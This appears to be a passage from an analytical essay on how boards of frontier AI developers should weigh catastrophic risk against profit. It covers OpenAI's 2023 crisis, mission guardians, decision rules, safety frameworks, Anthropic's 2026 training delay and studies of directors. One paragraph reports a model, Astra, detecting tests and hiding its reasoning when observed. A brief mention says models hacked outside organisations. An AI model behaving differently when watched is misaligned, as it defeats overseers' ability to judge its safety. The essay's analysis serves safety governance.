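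The employees and Microsoft had no vote on who sat on OpenAI's board. But they could leave the directors in charge of a company with no staff, which would have been poorly placed to benefit humanity. Many employees had a financial stake in OpenAI's success, though some may simply have trusted Altman more than the board.

An independent review later found that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker, who adds that people still dispute exactly what happened. People often describe the episode as a safety board losing to commercial interests. If the review was right, nobody has yet seen how OpenAI's staff would react to a board that stopped a dangerous release. They might accept a well-explained delay more readily than the sudden loss of their chief executive.

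Trust and safety partly overlap, because part-time directors learn about a model's dangers largely from the company's managers. A board that can't rely on the chief executive's word can't properly supervise safety. But any board, including one that cared only about profit, would have reason to dismiss a chief executive it couldn't believe. The crisis is therefore good evidence about who could force a board to retreat, but much weaker evidence about what happens when directors put safety first.

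### The lesson that Fried and Reiter draw from Ben & Jerry's

Critics usually worry that directors with a public mission will give in to investors and do too little. Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that these directors may also do too much. Fried and Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. Investors can't dismiss these guardians, and no pay scheme can reward them for success, because nobody can measure a benefit to humanity the way they measure profit. The guardians may therefore make a costly mistake that also sets back their own cause.

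Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. The consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000 and agreed to give it a board of independent directors with authority over its "social mission" and "brand integrity". Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. The directors thought these sales conflicted with the social mission. Opponents organised boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever went to court. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

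The directors didn't get what they wanted either. Before the announcement, the Israeli licensee's right to sell the ice cream would have come up for renewal. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling it permanently. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, so the directors can no longer damage Unilever.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors by dismissing Altman, then lost their own positions. Some of the company's reportedly most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing ventures, and the directors may have made OpenAI less safe. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely to have such a crisis because its designers included what they call a "kill switch", a supermajority vote that could end the trust and remove its directors. They expect any company that appoints guardians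 in future to want one too.

### How far the lesson applies to AI

Fried and Reiter found only three companies whose guardians could override investors and had a mission sharply at odds with profit. The chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk have controlling owners with a mission, but those missions fit well with making money. The clothing company Patagonia has a mission-driven owner but no outside investors to override. Two failures among three companies is a striking record, but the sample is too small to estimate how often such boards fail, and both failures are open to argument. Ben & Jerry's board worked for twenty years before its crisis. A group as large as Unilever gains and loses billions for many reasons. If the review was right, OpenAI's directors weren't pursuing the safety mission when they dismissed Altman. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an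 arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though this doesn't show which way he would lean.

The stakes were also much lower at Ben & Jerry's. Selling ice cream threatened no catastrophe for people outside the business, so almost no large loss to investors was justified. The worst case in the release example causes $5 trillion of harm, five times the value of a $1 trillion developer. On this crude measure, guardians who ruined four such companies for every disaster they prevented would still leave the world better off. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI, unlike ice cream, could pose a major threat to humanity, and they don't claim to know whether OpenAI would be better for society with less insulated directors.

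This objection weakens Fried and Reiter's point about investors' losses more than their point about guardians defeating their own purpose. The crude measure makes sense only if ruining a company prevents a disaster. If the researchers take their knowledge to a less careful rival, the investors lose their money and the danger remains. The employees who threatened to join Microsoft in 2023 showed how quickly that could happen. Fried and Reiter add that companies without guardians will rush to take the profitable opportunities that a guarded company gives up.

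A power to remove guardians has a serious drawback. Suppose the trustees expect investors to end the trust if it costs them more than $2 billion. They will then leave the board alone in the release example, where delay costs $2.8 billion, and step in only for cheap delays, which investors might have accepted anyway. The guardians would be most afraid to act in the expensive cases, where they were supposed to be useful. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little.

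Much depends on how hard it is for investors to use their power to remove trustees. Requiring near-unanimity would let them remove trustees who had clearly lost their judgement, while protecting those whose decisions had only slowed growth for a quarter. Anthropic seems to have aimed for something like this in its original plan, which required a larger majority as the trust became more powerful.

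The listing has weakened the comparison that Fried and Reiter made in May. They were reassured that investors could remove Anthropic's guardians. Now that the founders have 50.1% of the general vote, outside investors who lose money because of the trust probably can't do much about it without the founders' support. If the founders side with the trust, those investors are nearly as stuck as Unilever was. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports the company's warning that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

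### The pull of money and talent

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes nearly the opposite prediction, that boards with a public mission will slide back towards profit. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from Hart and Zingales, who used it for listed companies that face takeovers. A bidder might offer $55 for shares trading at $50 and plan to cover the premium by disbanding the safety team. A stockholder with 100 shares may dislike the plan, but her shares won't decide the outcome, so she takes the extra $500 and doesn't feel responsible. If enough stockholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Directors who see this coming may disband the safety team themselves to keep their jobs.

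Hart and Zingales suggested several defences, including shares with extra votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. Anthropic now has versions of both. Its founders' share makes a hostile takeover nearly impossible, and the trust chooses directors without regard to the share price.

The Harvard chapter, published in 2025, argues that such defences keep out the wrong people, because the greater danger at an AI company comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees, suppliers and others who are important to the business and have a large stake in its future profits. A developer depends on a small number of hard-to-replace researchers and on computing power from a few very large companies. These researchers and suppliers can press for faster growth without having a vote. The chapter's main evidence is Altman's return, which Fried and Reiter use to show that guardians are too powerful.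 Both readings can be correct, since the directors had the legal power to start a crisis but not enough practical power to get through it.

Drift may also reinforce itself. The people most worried about safety are often the first to leave after losing an argument, as some did at OpenAI, and those who remain are more likely to favour speed. The next board that tries to slow the company down will have fewer allies among the staff. But some employees would resign over a reckless release, and a board that wanted to delay could cite that risk to investors. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 also suggests that drift is not inevitable, even at the company where the evidence for it is strongest.

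Anthropic is better placed than OpenAI was in 2023 to resist an unhappy investor. According to Mowshowitz, it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it could survive for some time without new investment. Giving employees votes based on what they have pledged to charity also addresses the voting part of the superstakeholder problem fairly directly, but it doesn't affect their ability to leave.

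Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of these contracts. About $111 billion is due to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which are also stockholders. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Revenue was growing quickly, and a full year at the third quarter's $16.8 billion would cover the payments, though only narrowly at the upper end. A director appointed by the trust doesn't need to please Google or Amazon to keep her seat, but if she votes to hold back a model, the company will still owe them the money.

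## Rules for weighing a safety risk against profit

Directors must still decide how much danger to outsiders a given profit can justify, whoever appoints them. Their legal duties don't settle this. Delaware's balancing duty assigns no weights to the three interests, and OpenAI's charter bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions but doesn't set a level of risk that humanity should accept. A board can rely on instinct each time or adopt a rule before it knows which release the rule will block.

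Four kinds of rule are worth comparing. They use some or all of these quantities from the release example:

- *p*₀ is the chance of disaster if the company releases now, 0.2%.
- *p*₁ is the chance if it delays, 0.1%.
- *H* is the harm, $5 trillion.
- *C* is the cost of the delay, $3 billion.

Directors of Alphabet or Meta, unlike directors of a public benefit corporation, would need a business reason to follow any of these rules at their stockholders' expense.

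### Cost-benefit analysis

Under full social cost-benefit analysis, a board counts every loss equally, whoever bears it. It delays if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) · *H* > *C*.

If delaying a model's release would avoid $5 billion in expected harm, the board would delay at a cost of $3 billion but not at a cost of $12 billion.

The rule is broadly utilitarian, since it treats a dollar as mattering as much to the hospital as to a stockholder. Economists often add that when total gains exceed total losses, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but they usually don't. If the developer releases early to save $12 billion, its stockholders keep the money and the hospital bears extra risk without compensation. The rule also weighs a profit that the company gives up the same way as an injury that it inflicts, which many people would reject.

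### A fixed limit on risk

A board could instead refuse any release whose chance of disaster exceeds a limit *L*, whatever the profit. It releases only if

*p* ≤ *L*.

With a limit of 0.01%, the board can't release the model now or after the delay, because even the improved filters leave a risk ten times the limit. It would have to keep working on the filters or abandon the release.

This rule assumes that people have a claim not to face serious danger without their consent, and that other people's gains can't cancel it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has long used such limits. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial site should impose on any member of the public. For a single accident that could kill 50 people or more, it has suggested a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 per year. If the 0.2% in the example covers one year,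 the risk from the early release is ten times that ceiling.

The rule's main weakness is that it ignores a model's benefits. Under it, a board must reject a model that would cure a common cancer at a risk of 0.011% but may release a slightly better video generator at 0.009%. Small risks also add up. A hundred releases at 0.01% each carry a combined risk of almost 1%, so a board that wants to limit risk needs an annual limit for the whole company as well as one for each model.

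### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law generally requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The classic explanation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A 1974 statute extended the duty to people outside the workforce, such as a factory's neighbours.

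With a disproportion factor *D*, the board delays unless

*C* > *D* · (*p*₀ − *p*₁) · *H*.

If *D* is three, the board should accept any delay that costs up to $15 billion. It would therefore accept a delay that costs $12 billion, even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours release.

The factor favours the people at risk because the company creates the danger and keeps the profit. It also partly offsets optimism in the company's own estimates. But nobody can derive the right factor from first principles. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the British regulator suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and between two and ten for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk was. At a delay cost of $12 billion, raising the factor from two to three would change the board's decision from releasing to not releasing.

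The test also sets no limit on total risk. It covers only whether another precaution is worth taking, so a company with a very dangerous product and no affordable way to make it safer could go ahead. The British regulator closes this gap by adding a fixed limit. Above the limit, an activity must normally stop. Below it, the company must keep reducing the risk until further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

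### Absolute priority for safety

Under the strictest rule, the board chooses the option with the lowest chance of disaster and considers money only when options are equally safe. The ethical basis is that no profit justifies risking strangers' lives. The board would therefore choose the delay over the early release whether the delay cost $3 billion or $300 billion.

Taken literally, the rule forbids both options, because never releasing the model is even safer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can never reduce risks to precisely zero, and a company that insisted on zero would have to close. Under a more workable version, benefits to outsiders can justify extra risk but profit cannot. OpenAI's mission-only rule comes close to this.

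| Rule | If delay costs $3 billion | If delay costs $12 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company's own money only | Release now | Release now |
| Social cost-benefit | Delay | Release now |
| Limit of 0.01% | Neither option allowed | Neither option allowed |
| Reasonably practicable, factor of three | Delay | Delay |
| Absolute priority | Delay, or never release | Delay, or never release |

The rules also differ on when a board has done enough. Suppose the company can keep delaying, and each delay costs $3 billion and halves the remaining risk. Cost-benefit analysis supports only the first delay, because the second would avoid $2.5 billion in expected harm. With a disproportion factor of three, the board would pay for three delays and stop with the risk at 0.025%. Getting the risk below 0.01% would take five delays and $15 billion, and under absolute priority the board could never stop, because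 some risk would always remain.

For a developer, the British combination of a limit and a disproportion factor is probably the most sensible of these rules. The limit prevents the board from accepting too high a risk of catastrophe, however large the profit, and the factor makes the board keep reducing the risk once it is under the limit. The results still depend on the accuracy of the estimates used.

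### If a rival would release anyway

In the release example, a competitor will probably release something comparable soon. Attackers who can't get the developer's model may then use the competitor's, so waiting prevents less harm. If the rival's release removes a share *r* of the safety gain, the cost-benefit test becomes

(1 − *r*) · (*p*₀ − *p*₁) · *H* > *C*.

If *r* is 60%, the delay fails because it costs $3 billion and avoids only $2 billion in harm. It passes only if *r* is below 40%. With a disproportion factor of three, the board would still delay at 60%, because it would accept a cost of up to $6 billion. *r* affects the 0.01% limit only if the board measures the risk that its release adds to the world instead of the total risk from its model.

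This argument is worth considering, because a developer that ruins itself to stop attackers from using one of two equally dangerous models has helped nobody. But executives who want to release can almost always make it, and directors should look for an error in it. Executives include the rival when they estimate the danger but leave it out when they estimate the cost. If the rival picks up $2 billion of the developer's lost profit, as in the portfolio comparison, society loses only $1 billion, and a delay that avoids $2 billion in harm passes the test again.

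Directors should first ask whether the rival has released its model or only might, and whether their own testers have tried it on the same tasks. Better performance at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, isn't evidence that a model is better at break-ins. Directors also need evidence that the rival's safeguards are weaker. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed between July and September 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations, so any of them could have called the other three careless.

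Some attackers would switch to another available model if a developer withheld its own. But releasing a second model also gives attackers a second set of filters to try, so even a model identical to an existing one can add to the danger.

The board's decision may also affect the rival's behaviour, since an early release may hurry the rival and a delay may allow it to wait. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's safety practices spread because recruits, customers and journalists reward them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in that practice. Amodei has good reason to favour this theory, but there is some support for it. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to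 give outside evaluators access inside the company. If a delay makes the rival a little more careful, *r* is smaller than the board thinks, and could even be negative.

### If every board accepts the argument

If two developers are both in the position of the one in the example, each board calculates that delaying alone would avoid $2 billion in harm and cost its company $3 billion, so each releases. If both had waited, they would have avoided the full $5 billion in harm. Neither would have lost customers to the other, so by the earlier assumption each would have lost only about $1 billion. Each board correctly predicted that the other would release, but the predictions came true only because both boards acted on them.

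The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of such races from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Two players choose between racing and pausing. The result depends on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the technology, and how sure they are that a prize exists. In one of the four outcomes, both players would rather pause but fear that the other will take advantage, roughly the situation of the two boards. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The more the players expect the winner to gain, the fewer situations in which an agreement makes sense for both.

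In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

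A single board can still help by publishing a promise to wait if named rivals make the same promise and let outsiders check that they keep it. This works only if the companies can verify each other's conduct, and they would need legal advice first, because competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Amodei proposed an antitrust waiver for such agreements in his first essay on pacing, published in September.

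### When experts disagree about the probability

Informed people disagree widely about the dangers. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027.

The board doesn't always have to settle such disputes. In the release example, delay passes the cost-benefit test if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.06 percentage points, since 0.06% of $5 trillion is $3 billion. Directors can ask each expert whether delay would reduce the risk by more than that. If they all say yes, their other disagreements don't matter for this decision.

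If the experts' estimates support different decisions, the way the board combines them may decide the outcome. Suppose three experts think the delay would cut the risk by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The delay is worth $18.5 billion using the average, 0.37 points, but $5 billion using the middle estimate. Expected harm depends on the average, so the most worried expert has the most influence, and an executive could change the answer by leaving her out of the meeting. The board should therefore choose the experts itself.

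Tests can also mislead everyone in the same direction. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A board with a fixed risk limit has to decide who bears the burden of proof in such a case. An inconclusive test blocks the release if the company must show that the risk is below 0.01%, but allows it if the safety staff must show that the risk is above 0.01%.

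### Irreversible harm and postponed benefits

Delaying a release has extra value only if the company tests the model in the meantime and expects to learn something, because the board can still release the model later but cannot undo a disaster. Suppose the 0.2% estimate reflects a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that would raise the chance of disaster to 2%. If the delay reveals whether the flaw exists, the board can cancel the release if there is a flaw, and avoid the whole $10 billion in expected harm instead of half. From that it must subtract the profit and other benefits it would lose by cancelling.

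Delay can do irreversible harm as well. A patient who would have got the right diagnosis in March may be dead by May. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, who favour preparing to slow AI down if necessary, warn against taking the cost lightly, because advances in AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. With *B* for the benefits that outsiders lose through the delay, the cost-benefit test becomes

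(*p*₀ − *p*₁) · *H* > *C* + *B*.

In the example, *B* would have to exceed $2 billion to justify an early release. If the model brought outsiders $20 billion in benefits a year, a six-week delay would cost them about $2.3 billion, just enough to change the decision. But the board should count only the benefits people lose by waiting, and should leave out any they could get from existing models.

These benefits don't fit easily into the British test. If the board applies a disproportion factor of three to *B*, it counts a patient's death from the delay as a third of a death from a cyberattack. The factor exists because the company profits from other people's risk, so the board should apply it only to the company's own money. It would then delay if the avoided harm is at least *C*/*D* + *B*. If the delay costs the company $12 billion and *D* is three, the company's cost counts as $4 billion,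 and the delay is worthwhile as long as outsiders lose no more than $1 billion.

### Foreigners and future people

The disaster in the example strikes several countries. If 30% of the harm falls in the developer's own country and the board ignores the rest, the delay is worth only $1.5 billion and fails the cost-benefit test. The board has little reason to ignore foreigners in this case. They face the same danger from the same decision and have even less influence over the company's regulators than people at home do. The Delaware statute's phrase "materially affected" has no geographical limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic both say they work for humanity.

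If a board values harm by what people would pay to avoid it, it can undercount harm to foreigners without openly excluding them, because people in poor countries can't pay much. A blackout that kills a thousand people in a poor country would then count for less than one that kills a thousand in a rich country. The board can avoid this by using the same value for every life.

Economists usually discount future costs, because money invested today will grow. At 3% a year, a dollar of harm in a century counts as about five cents today. Discounting is reasonable for property damage but much harder to defend for deaths, since a child who dies in 2126 loses as much as one who dies now.

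Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future people from ever living, and philosophers disagree about whether that makes it worse. A board may not need to resolve the question, because the figures for people alive today are already overwhelming. Even at $1 million a life, much less than American regulators use, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as $8 quadrillion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of that is worth $8 billion, more than enough to justify the delay in the example. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so anyone who can imagine a route to extinction could use cost-benefit analysis to block any release. Someone else could equally claim a one-in-a-million chance that the delay itself leads to extinction by letting a reckless rival take the lead. For risks of this kind, a board should ask for evidence of a specific way the harm could happen before it does this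 calculation.

### The rules in developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic used to have something close to a fixed limit. Its earlier policies defined capability levels and the protections each required and, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed it to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. Its reason, given in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now publishes recommendations for all developers but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

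In its place, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks. This is cost-benefit analysis in words, with no figure for the risk that Anthropic would accept. The policy does contain two promises to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that have doubled the pace of AI progress:

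- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The most common case falls between these, with a competitor close behind whose safeguards are doubtful. The developer in the release example faces this case, so neither promise would help the hospital. The policy also has no specific threshold for a model's ability to help people break into computers, though Anthropic says it addresses other risks elsewhere and would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

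Whether the promises apply yet is in dispute. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for the pace of progress. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Under the policy, though, Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

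The best feature of the policy is that both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report if the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and then inform the board and the trust. When the rule applies, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. The rule gives the trustees a power over a safety decision that they otherwise lack, but the board can change the policy after merely consulting them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

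OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still uses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, including biological, chemical and cyber ones. Before release, a model that reaches the "high" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model at the "critical" level also needs them during development. The framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently", so OpenAI decides case by case how much risk the limit allows.

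The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it attaches four conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. 80,000 Hours paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which is a little unfair because it leaves out these conditions. In the release example, the rival has not released its system, so OpenAI could not yet rely on the clause.

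A board could combine the stricter limit in OpenAI's clause on when a developer may use the argument about rivals with the stricter requirement in Anthropic's policy on who must accept it.

Violating either document may not be illegal. California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, but both companies have separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic has a compliance framework that addresses the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. A director who wants a rule about rivals to legally bind the company should ask which document contains it.

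### Anthropic's training delay in November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

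Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Two outside groups have estimated what these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Lifland | Gould and Bostock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
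| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that a wait achieves less than expected because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that developers maintain it throughout a period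 of very rapid progress, whereas Anthropic calls it an experiment.

These figures measure the length of a delay, not how much it improves safety. In the release example, the delay is useful only because the company improves the filters during it. If 100 extra people make it much harder to steal Anthropic's models, a six-week delay could be well worth it even though dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. But the same estimate suggests that Anthropic gave up little of its lead, so the delay is poor evidence of how much profit the company would sacrifice. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American developers.

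techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, makes two further points. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't check that the company postponed anything. And Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed in October a delay of more than a month, as a risk to investors. The newsletter accepts that something probably moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were also buying them that day.

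Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. The delay weakens that reading, because Anthropic has now taken a small step alone that slows this work. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small would take many years, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz objects that he doesn't explain how he would find out that he was wrong. Anthropic's board could answer this objection by deciding in advance which test results would make the company stop.

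### What a board paper should contain

Before a release like the one in the example, the directors need a written paper that lets them apply their rule and see how much depends on each estimate. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a good model for the technical part, since they must cover the possible harms, the evidence about what the model can do, the safeguards and how well they work, and any departures from earlier promises. The board's paper should add the following:

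- All the realistic options, including release to a limited group, such as security firms that could fix weaknesses first, and no release at all.
- For each option, who might be hurt and how badly, with a range for the probability and the names of the experts at each end of it.
- The costs to the company, to customers and to outsiders on separate lines. Under the mission-only rule, OpenAI's directors should get the revenue forecast in a different paper.
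- The result under the board's chosen rule, and how far each estimate would have to move to reverse it. In the example, the delay stops being worthwhile if it cuts the risk by less than 0.06 percentage points.
- Any argument about rivals, with the evidence for it and the effect of the rival on both the harm and the cost.
- The warning signs that would make the company withdraw the model, and the name of the person who can withdraw it at three in the morning.

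The safety staff should write their own recommendation, and executives should not edit it. The paper should disclose how much stock its authors own, and at least one reviewer should own none. Anthropic already requires the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to be independent in this way, and asks them to publish their disagreements.

Directors should get the paper early enough to order another test. If they see it the night before the launch, the company may already have promised customers a date, and a delay will cost more than it would have when the testers first found the problem.

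## Whether the wording of a duty changes what directors do

Directors may read a full description of the danger to the hospital and still vote for the more profitable option. Delaware's balancing duty and OpenAI's mission-only rule both depend on the wording of a statute or charter to change some of those votes. Most of the evidence on whether wording has this effect comes from ordinary companies, and it is mixed. Directors seem to take their legal duties seriously, but those who are allowed but not required to protect outsiders rarely do so.

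### An experiment with serving directors

Rose (2007), in *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, ran the most direct test. At a training seminar, he recruited 34 serving directors of Fortune 200 companies, who had sat on an average of six boards. He randomly assigned half of them to decide two cases as directors of a listed company, and the other half to decide the same cases as partners in a private partnership, who in Rose's view have no legal duty to maximize anyone's wealth.

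In the first case, a temporary gap in federal rules allows the business to cut down one of the last old-growth forests in Oregon. In the second, a factory releases two toxins equally dangerous to people's health, but the government has limited only one. Controlling the other would reduce profits every year. In both cases, the profit estimates already account for good and bad publicity.

| | Protect the forest | Control the unregulated toxin |
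| --- | --- | --- |
| Voted yes as a director | 1 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
| Voted yes as a partner | 7 of 17 | 14 of 17 |
| Expected most other directors to vote yes | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| Expected most other partners to vote yes | 6 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

Rose reports that chance would produce each gap between directors and partners less than 0.1% of the time. That is right for the toxin case, but an exact test, which suits groups this small, gives about 4% for the forest case.

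In interviews afterwards, every participant recognized the ethical problem. Nearly all who had voted as directors said they did so because of their legal duty to shareholders, and many found this upsetting. Those who had voted as partners didn't mention legal liability. Rose attributed the difference to "prospective rationality", meaning that people who expect to have to defend a decision choose the one that is easiest to defend. He concluded that more ethics training would change little and that changing the law would do more.

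If directors think this way, the balancing duty may allow them to protect the hospital without pressuring them to, because they can easily defend either an early release or a delay. OpenAI's rule should put more pressure on them, since they can't openly defend a release by pointing to the revenue.

However, the experiment varied more than the legal duty. Unlike a director, a partner who gives up profit is spending her own money, and many honest people are more generous with their own money than with other people's. Some partners may also have wanted to look good, since 14 voted to control the toxin but only 8 expected most other partners to do so. Rose replies that participants' beliefs about what companies owe society predicted their votes as partners but not as directors. That supports his explanation only weakly, because nearly all the directors voted the same way, leaving very little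 variation for their beliefs to predict.

No one voted as a director whose charter required her to weigh public health, either. The closest was a man who had served on real boards as a "social responsibility officer", whose job was to speak up for the public. He was the only participant in the director group to vote against profit in both cases. He argued that the estimates had probably missed the long-term cost of harming people. A Delaware court would normally accept that business reason from a director who believed it, so the others could have used it too.

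### Personal values under the same law

Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, found that directors under the same law answer these questions differently, so legal duties don't settle them. They sent a questionnaire to the directors and chief executives of every listed company in Sweden. They received replies from 502 directors (about 37% of those approached) and 126 chief executives and deputies (about 30%).

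Four of the questions came from real lawsuits in which a board had to choose between its shareholders and somebody else. In one, the company that owned the Chicago Cubs baseball team refused to install floodlights, partly because night games might harm the neighbourhood, even though they would have brought in more money. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with each side. The researchers combined most of the answers into a score for how far each person favoured shareholders, and compared it with the person's results on a standard test of personal values.

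Directors who cared more about power, achievement and independence favoured shareholders more, while those who cared more about the welfare of all people and nature favoured them less. These four values accounted for 21% of the variation in scores.

A director's role on the board also mattered a great deal. Swedish employees can appoint two or three directors at all but the smallest companies, and these directors owe the company the same legal duties as the rest of the board. Whether a director was an employee representative explained another 16% of the variation. When the case concerned employees, the representatives sided with them and the other directors sided with shareholders. In the cases about consumers and the neighbourhood, the representatives also leaned towards shareholders, though less strongly than the other directors.

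The groups also chose which philosophy the company should post on its website. All of them preferred a promise to serve everyone with a stake in the company over a promise to maximize shareholders' wealth, although most had just sided with shareholders in the specific cases. A director's support for a public-spirited mission statement is therefore poor evidence of how she will vote on a release.

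Differences in method explain part of the apparent contradiction between the Swedish results and Rose's. A director who leans slightly towards shareholders and one who leans strongly would both vote to cut down the forest, and only a rating scale would show the difference. Courts had also ruled both ways in the lawsuits behind the Swedish questions, so respondents had more reason to think that the law left them a choice. However, a rating has no consequences for the director who gives it, and the people who didn't reply to the Swedish survey may think differently. Every respondent worked under Swedish law, so the survey also can't show what effect a different law would have.

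Adams and Licht (2025), in *Shareholderism around the World*, later asked 1,109 directors in 23 countries similar questions. Attitudes did not differ noticeably between common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, and civil-law countries. Directors' values and personal backgrounds explained more than legal tradition did. Directors who had grown up outside the company's home country were more sympathetic to groups other than shareholders, while a director's sex mattered less than many people assume. Adams and Licht suggest that laws telling directors how to deliberate may have limited effect.

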